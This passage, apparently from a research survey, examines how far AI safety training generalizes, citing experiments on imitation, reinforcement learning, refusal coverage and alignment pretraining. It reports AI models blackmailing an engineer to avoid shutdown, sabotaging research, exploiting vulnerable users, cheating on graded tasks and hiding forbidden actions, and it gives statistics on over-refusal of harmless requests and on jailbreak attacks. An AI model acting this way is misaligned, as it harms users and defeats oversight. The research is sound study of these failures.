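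The theorem compares the Lipschitz constants of the two functions. This constant, written Lip, is the largest amount by which the controller changes per unit of change in the task. When it is large, similar tasks can need very different controllers, so examples from one task are less informative about the next. Under certain conditions on the matrices,

Lip(K_safe) ≥ c · Lip(K_unsafe), with c = α³ / [‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)].

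The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the matrices' most extreme effects line up. In a one-dimensional system α is 1, and if B and R are also 1, c is 1/(6A). If A is 0.01, the safe controller is at least about 17 times as sensitive to the task. If A is 0.2, c is about 0.83, so the theorem doesn't establish that the safe controller is more sensitive. But in simulations the safe controller's estimated constant was consistently higher, even when the theorem's conditions didn't hold.

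The researchers then trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. In one experiment, a small neural network steered a simulated quadcopter, a drone with four rotors, to different targets. In another, Llama-3.2-1B handled customer records through a simulated web browser by imitating GPT-5.2. The safe version of GPT-5.2 had rules in its prompt, such as telling the user before saving personal information. The table gives the distance between the student's actions and the teacher's, on a different scale for each experiment:

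| Agent | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter | Avoids dangerous areas | 0.61 | 144.7 |
| Quadcopter | Withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.2 |
| Customer records | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |
| Customer records | Follows safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |

The customer-records result is more relevant to language models. On new tasks, the error rose by 57 per cent with the safe teacher and by 7 per cent with the other teacher. This supports Wei and colleagues' idea that abilities extend further than safeguards.

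This comparison of two teachers doesn't support the stronger claim that safety fails to transfer at all. It doesn't include a measurement of the student before training, so the safe teacher's student may still have become much safer than it was at the start. Imitation error also doesn't measure harm, since a student can depart from its teacher in harmless ways.

Shen's agents did much better on several kinds of new task, probably in part because their instructions stated the rules. In the customer-records experiment, the safety rules were only in the teacher's prompt, so the student had to work out from examples when a warning was necessary. Shen also used reinforcement learning, which penalised the agent's own violations, whereas the student only copied a teacher. No experiment has yet varied these two factors separately.

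### Effects on later reinforcement learning

Safety training can also influence what a model later learns from rewards that take no account of safety. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning with simulated users. Half of the users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded advice they wanted to hear even if it would harm them. In one setting, the model acted as a life coach for people tempted by harmful behaviour such as drug use. A separate judge model scored how strongly each response encouraged that behaviour. Eshuijs and colleagues subtracted the average score for ordinary users from the average for gameable users and recorded the largest gap during training.

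Two purely pretrained models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B, developed large gaps in this setting. Chat models of the same size, which had already received safety training, showed little or no harmful exploitation. So the earlier training changed the outcome of a later stage that had its own prompts and rewards. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute this to the chat models seldom producing harmful encouragement, which left reinforcement learning little of it to reinforce. But the chat models had also learned to follow instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

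The protection depended on the setting. Among 11 chat models, larger ones exploited gameable users less in the life-coach conversations, with a correlation of −0.84 between model size and the gap in exploitation between gameable users and others. The correlation was +0.81 when a general chatbot gave advice on starting a harmful habit, and +0.72 in conversations about politics. Telling the general chatbot that it was a therapist broke the link between size and greater exploitation. The result came close to the life-coach pattern only when the researchers also described the user's vulnerability openly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit signs that caution is needed, but they are also better at noticing and exploiting subtle signs that a user wants approval.

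Tests run before the reinforcement learning poorly predicted which models would go wrong. In the life-coach setting, the Qwen1.5 chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all started with a gap of zero, but the 4-billion-parameter model eventually exploited gameable users more than two smaller models did. Models can therefore behave alike on the available tests and still respond differently to the same later training, as we would expect if data leaves behaviour undetermined. A standard measure of jailbreak resistance was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations between −0.09 and 0.21 across the three settings.

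## Can broader or earlier safety data close the gap?

Lian and colleagues argue that adding more data can't close the gap, because any safety training added after pretraining leaves some inputs uncovered, however large the dataset. They call for new architectures that build ethical constraints into the way a model stores knowledge, but they don't propose one.

Safety training can affect how a model responds to prompts that its data does not contain. It reduced unsafe answers by about 80 per cent in languages that the data left out. No dataset can list every prompt, but developers can choose examples that transfer well to other prompts. They can also change the pretrained model so that it behaves more safely where safety training has no effect.

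*Broadening the training set for alignment*, an online forum essay, compares training data to an island. For a network that recognises forks, a new fork of a familiar design is near the shore, while a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is far out at sea. Most safety tests stay close to the shore. According to the essay, training a chatbot and hoping that its good behaviour extends to running the world is also far out at sea.

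### How many combinations there are

Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse requests on 200 harmful topics, in 100 languages, 50 formats (plain text, a cipher, a data file) and 20 kinds of task (a question, a translation, a tool call). The number of combinations is

200 × 100 × 50 × 20 = 20,000,000.

The first stage of Olmo 3's later training used about 90,000 safety examples. Even if each had a different combination, they would cover less than half of one per cent of the 20 million combinations. Adding one more factor with ten values, such as the role that the user asks the model to play, would raise the total to 200 million.

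Far fewer examples are enough if each factor affects refusal separately. The log-odds of refusing are then a sum:

z = constant + topic + language + format + task

The developer can start from one combination and change one factor at a time, which takes 367 prompts (1 + 199 + 99 + 49 + 19). The log-odds at those prompts determine the log-odds at all 20 million combinations.

The earlier model with shared features shows what a single training prompt does in this case. Give each prompt one feature per factor, all of equal size, so that the overlap between two prompts is the share of factors they have in common. The model starts by refusing everything with probability 0.1, and training continues until it refuses prompt a with probability 0.99:

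| Factors in common with a | Overlap | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

A cipher version of the same request differs from the original only in format, so the model refuses it 95 per cent of the time. But a harmless question in the original's language, format and kind of task differs only in topic, and the model refuses it just as often. The dataset therefore needs harmless prompts in each language, format and kind of task, so that refusal depends only on topic.

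Real factors interact to some extent. For example, if a cipher keeps the model from recognizing the topic, the topic's effect depends on the format. If every pair of factors has its own effect, the developer needs 41,263 prompts instead of 367, which is still feasible. If every full combination has its own effect, the developer needs all 20 million, as with a lookup table. The transfer experiments suggest that language interacts less with other factors than tool use does.

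### Adding the cases that fail

The most direct remedy is to add the failing inputs to the training data. Training on refusals that follow a harmful opening covers partial responses, and consistency training covers prompts that have no written answers. Anthropic tried adding the failing inputs to address a failure it found in its Claude 4 models.

The failure, known as agentic misalignment, appeared in fictional scenarios where the model works as an autonomous agent and can reach its goal by unethical means. Depending on the scenario, it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage research, or frame someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether some part of the training had rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety data, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools.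 They think that in situations the data did not cover, the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do.

This is a milder form of Lian and colleagues' view, and there is some evidence for it. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if its safety training were partly tied to the Claude character. Reinforcement learning also reduced the misbehaviour, even in a model without the new data, so the rewards probably did not cause the problem.

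Kutasov and colleagues generated about 10,000 scenarios similar to the tests, with responses in which the model resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on these 30 million tokens lowered Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. They then generated new responses with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and be open about uncertainty, and removed the instruction before training. The new responses contained more ethical reasoning, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3 per cent. With 85 million tokens of such data, it fell to about 1 per cent.

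Training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits, which look for many kinds of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model whose training included such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on them. Training on a test also does harm, because the developer loses a way of detecting misalignment.

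The effects of targeted data sometimes extend beyond the tests it was designed to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with jailbreaks. Each agent worked on one failure. It proposed a method and data, trained the target model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried to improve several public benchmarks at once without damaging general ability. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark left out of the search and in audits with longer conversations. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

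The difference may come from the variety of the targets. Kutasov and colleagues' first datasets were all variations on one kind of temptation, while an agent that has to improve several benchmarks together gains little from a method that helps with only one. The claim is also narrower, because a fix for deception that works on a new test of deception has generalized less than one that would make a model less likely to sabotage research.

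Changing one factor and leaving the rest of the prompt alone is a way to add coverage that takes less work. Kutasov and colleagues kept the user requests in their existing reinforcement-learning prompts and added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human user was always present. Mixing in these prompts still made the model improve slightly faster on the agentic tests, and the difference was statistically significant, though their introduction calls the reduction in misalignment substantial. The result is roughly what we would expect if the effects of separate factors add up, since the model could learn from a familiar harmful topic that the presence of tools makes no difference.

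Adding only refusals risks making the model refuse harmless requests. Olmo-3-7B became safer in 59 languages but began to refuse about a fifth of the harmless requests. Murray and colleagues' work on false premises suggests also adding examples of the same kind of input where the model should help. For instance, a developer who finds a jailbreak written as a coding exercise needs to add ordinary coding exercises along with the dangerous ones.

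### Teaching reasons

In Kutasov and colleagues' most efficient dataset, a user who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking norms or evading oversight asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer. The conversations involve no agents or tools. Training on 3 million tokens of this "difficult advice" matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. The model trained on this data also scored better than the others on the overall measure of misaligned behaviour in an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

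How they made the data helps explain the result. They divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should act and why, into short sections and had Claude write a dilemma for each. Claude then revised the dilemma, drafted an answer, and rewrote the answer while referring to the relevant section. When they skipped revising the dilemmas, the misalignment rate rose from about 1 to 2 per cent, which was within the margin of error. When they skipped rewriting the answers, it rose to 19 per cent, close to the original model's 22 per cent.

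Both versions covered the same kind of prompt, so prompt coverage can't account for the difference between 19 and 1 per cent. Better answers increased the transfer, presumably because an answer that explains why blackmail is wrong moves the weights in a more general direction than one that merely avoids it. Kutasov and colleagues reach the same conclusion, though the rewriting may have changed more about the answers than the quality of their reasons. The data was also closer to the test in one respect than its format suggests, because both involve a choice between a goal and the rules.

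They then taught the constitution more directly. They trained a purely pretrained model on AI-written documents about Claude and its values, in the style of ordinary pretraining text, and followed this with a short round of chat training. Using a large set of these documents together with fictional stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The model learned the content less well when they turned the same documents into questions and answers. They suggest that a model picks up facts about the world from documents, whereas a chat in which the assistant states unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

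One set of about 12,000 stories showed characters setting boundaries, handling criticism and staying calm in hard conversations, and narrated their thoughts. Adding these stories to the documents lowered the rates of blackmail and other misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

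Training on these documents changes the model that later safety training starts from. A small Claude model trained on them kept its advantage over one that was not, even after both went through reinforcement learning for harmlessness. But the model had not fully taken on the character they described. It answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what it believes itself, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed the same difference.

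Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of the starting model more cleanly. They trained pretrained models on documents about a specification (a text that sets out how the model should behave), then fine-tuned them on examples of good behaviour. Two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described, because the fine-tuning data was consistent with both sets of values. Developers can thus use earlier training text to narrow the range of values a model might learn from the same safety data.

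OpenAI has found wide transfer without such documents. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI's researchers added a small amount of data on traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction to ordinary reinforcement learning, using realistic conversations in medicine, law, education and other fields. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, though this count does not show how large the gains were. Training on health conversations alone improved results on tests of deception and of cheating for reward, and training without any health or science data improved results on health. These two results show that the benefit extended beyond the subjects of the training prompts.

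### Training that stays in its context

Anthropic's later experience was less encouraging. In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By then, newer models had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

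The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets on one family of failures and describe the ones that worked best. Most of their attempts with data close to the test support Lindsey's account. They admit they can't fully explain their successes, which limits how well they can predict what the same methods will do in new settings. Developers can find data that transfers well by trial and error, but they need a test that resembles the eventual failure, and no such test exists for failures nobody has thought of.

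An Anthropic experiment from August 2026 shows how sharply a model can separate contexts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and others deliberately trained a version of Claude, nicknamed Hacker Opus, on the worst reinforcement-learning tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model cheated on graded tasks of all kinds. Elsewhere, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the prompt said its answer would be graded and a grader was plainly visible, the researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused to do.

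Astral Codex Ten contrasts this with emergent misalignment, where training on insecure code made a model malicious in general. That result had given some people in AI safety, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, hope that a few good examples might spread as widely as the bad ones, so that safety training would not be confined to "tiny islands". Hacker Opus weakens that hope. Its bad behaviour spread between graded tasks but not beyond them, so good behaviour learned in chat could likewise fail to spread beyond chat. The remedy would be for developers to include the relevant context in the safety data, with prompts where a grader is visible and the right answer is still to refuse.

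### Traits without harmful examples

If principles transfer, training on data that contains no harmful requests might still teach a model to refuse them. In *Latent Personality Alignment*, Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) tested this with 66 short statements adapted from personality questionnaires. The model learned to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the other 21, which expressed malice, flattery or a tendency to make things up.

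So small a dataset would normally teach little beyond the statements themselves. Le and colleagues therefore used latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations while it learns. If f(x) stands for the activations on statement x and y for the right answer, the aim is

minimise over θ: E[max over δ of L(f(x) + δ, y)].

The inner step finds the disturbance δ that does most to make the model answer wrongly, and the outer step trains the weights so that the model answers correctly despite it. This adds no new prompts to the training data, but it trains the model on internal states that the 66 statements alone would never produce. Some of those states may resemble the ones a jailbreak causes.

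The training took 5 to 10 minutes. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests for which each attack succeeded:

| Attack | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before → after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 17 → 5 | 3 → 3 |
| Optimised string added to the prompt (GCG) | 27 → 0 | 40 → 34 |
| Another model rewrites the prompt (PAIR) | 25 → 3 | 15 → 11 |
| Branching search over rewritten prompts (TAP) | 26 → 6 | 21 → 20 |

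Llama 3 became far more resistant, but Llama 2 hardly changed. On further collections of harmful requests, Llama 3's average failure rate fell from 6.9 to 2.6 per cent. Reversing the answers, so that the model agreed with the malicious statements, raised the branching attack's success rate to 38 per cent, which suggests that the traits themselves mattered. The optimised string succeeded 20 per cent of the time against the reversed version, still slightly less often than against the original model, so the adversarial procedure may explain some of the improvement.

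Both models had already been through ordinary safety training that included many harmful requests. The statements may have strengthened existing refusals, and the experiment can't show that traits alone would create them. The trained model also refused 97.3 per cent of prompts in a test made of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Le and colleagues present this as an improvement on the 99.6 per cent of an earlier method, but at either rate, a model refuses almost anything that looks suspicious.

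In the same comparison, training on trait statements did better on ordinary requests than the earlier method, which used latent adversarial training with thousands of harmful requests and their refusals. The earlier method blocked nearly every attack on Llama 2, but the model's score on harmless requests fell from 78 to 13 per cent. With the trait statements, that score was 79 per cent. A stronger setting of the trait method cut the optimised string's success rate on Llama 2 to 16 per cent, but it also lowered the score on harmless requests to 60 per cent. Training on traits therefore also involves a trade-off between safety and needless refusal, though a milder one.

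### Safety text in pretraining

When a model returns to its pretrained behaviour on prompts its safety data does not cover, what it does depends on its pretraining data. Lian and colleagues treat this return as a reason for pessimism, but it also means that safer pretraining data could help. A safer pretrained model would be safer on those prompts even if later safety training transferred to none of them. It would also be a safer reference model for a KL penalty.

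*Alignment Pretraining* is the fullest test of this idea. It compares four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality data. One model was trained on the ordinary mix, and another on the same mix with most text about AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary mix plus about 1 per cent AI-written documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents were written as research papers, news stories, lectures and science fiction, and explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

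The test offered the model two actions in scenarios about deception, power-seeking or avoiding shutdown. For 2,671 questions based on articles, the researchers had generated thousands of documents about similar situations. They wrote none for another 1,503 questions based on textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any later training:

| Pretraining data | Article questions (%) | Textbook questions (%) |
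|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45 | 40 |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51 | 40 |
| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9 | 6 |

The article questions are close to training on the test, so the textbook column is better evidence. The extra text worked just as well there. Random choice would give 50 per cent, so the ordinary model had only a weak preference for either action. The extra text may have created a preference where the model had almost none, which is easier than replacing a strong harmful tendency. Answering a two-option question is also far from acting safely as an agent, which models of this size can't do.

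Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones. Removing text about AIs tempted to deceive their developers leaves a model with no bad example to copy, but also with no example of the temptation being resisted. After later training, the model given extra text about misaligned AI was even less misaligned than the ordinary one. *Alignment Pretraining* relates this to work by Maini and colleagues suggesting that some toxic text helps a model recognise what it should avoid.

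Later training narrowed the gap between the models, but it made the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI slightly worse, even though the first stage of that later training included 150,000 safety examples. This is likely because the examples trained models to refuse toxic or dangerous requests from users, while the test was about an AI's own deception and pursuit of power, which pretraining had covered but the safety examples had not.

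Developers don't have to repeat pretraining to get most of the benefit. *Alignment Pretraining* also tested adding the good examples only at the end, where they made up half of an extra billion tokens. After later training, and without a prompt asking for good behaviour, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent when the examples ran throughout pretraining. The late version used less than a tenth as many examples. Concentration may matter as much as timing, because the examples made up half of the tokens in the final stage but only a hundredth in the longer run.

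Ability fell modestly. The average score on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and following instructions dropped from 49 to 45 per cent when the examples appeared throughout pretraining, and to 47 per cent when they were inserted late. Each condition had only one pretraining run, which took the equivalent of about 20,000 hours on a single high-end chip, so chance could account for part of these differences. Pretraining on good examples also did not protect models from emergent misalignment when they were later fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data.

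It is not known whether 1 per cent of such text would have the same effect in a model hundreds of times larger, or after the long reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. Anthropic has postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is revising its pretraining data and reinforcement-learning tasks to improve alignment.
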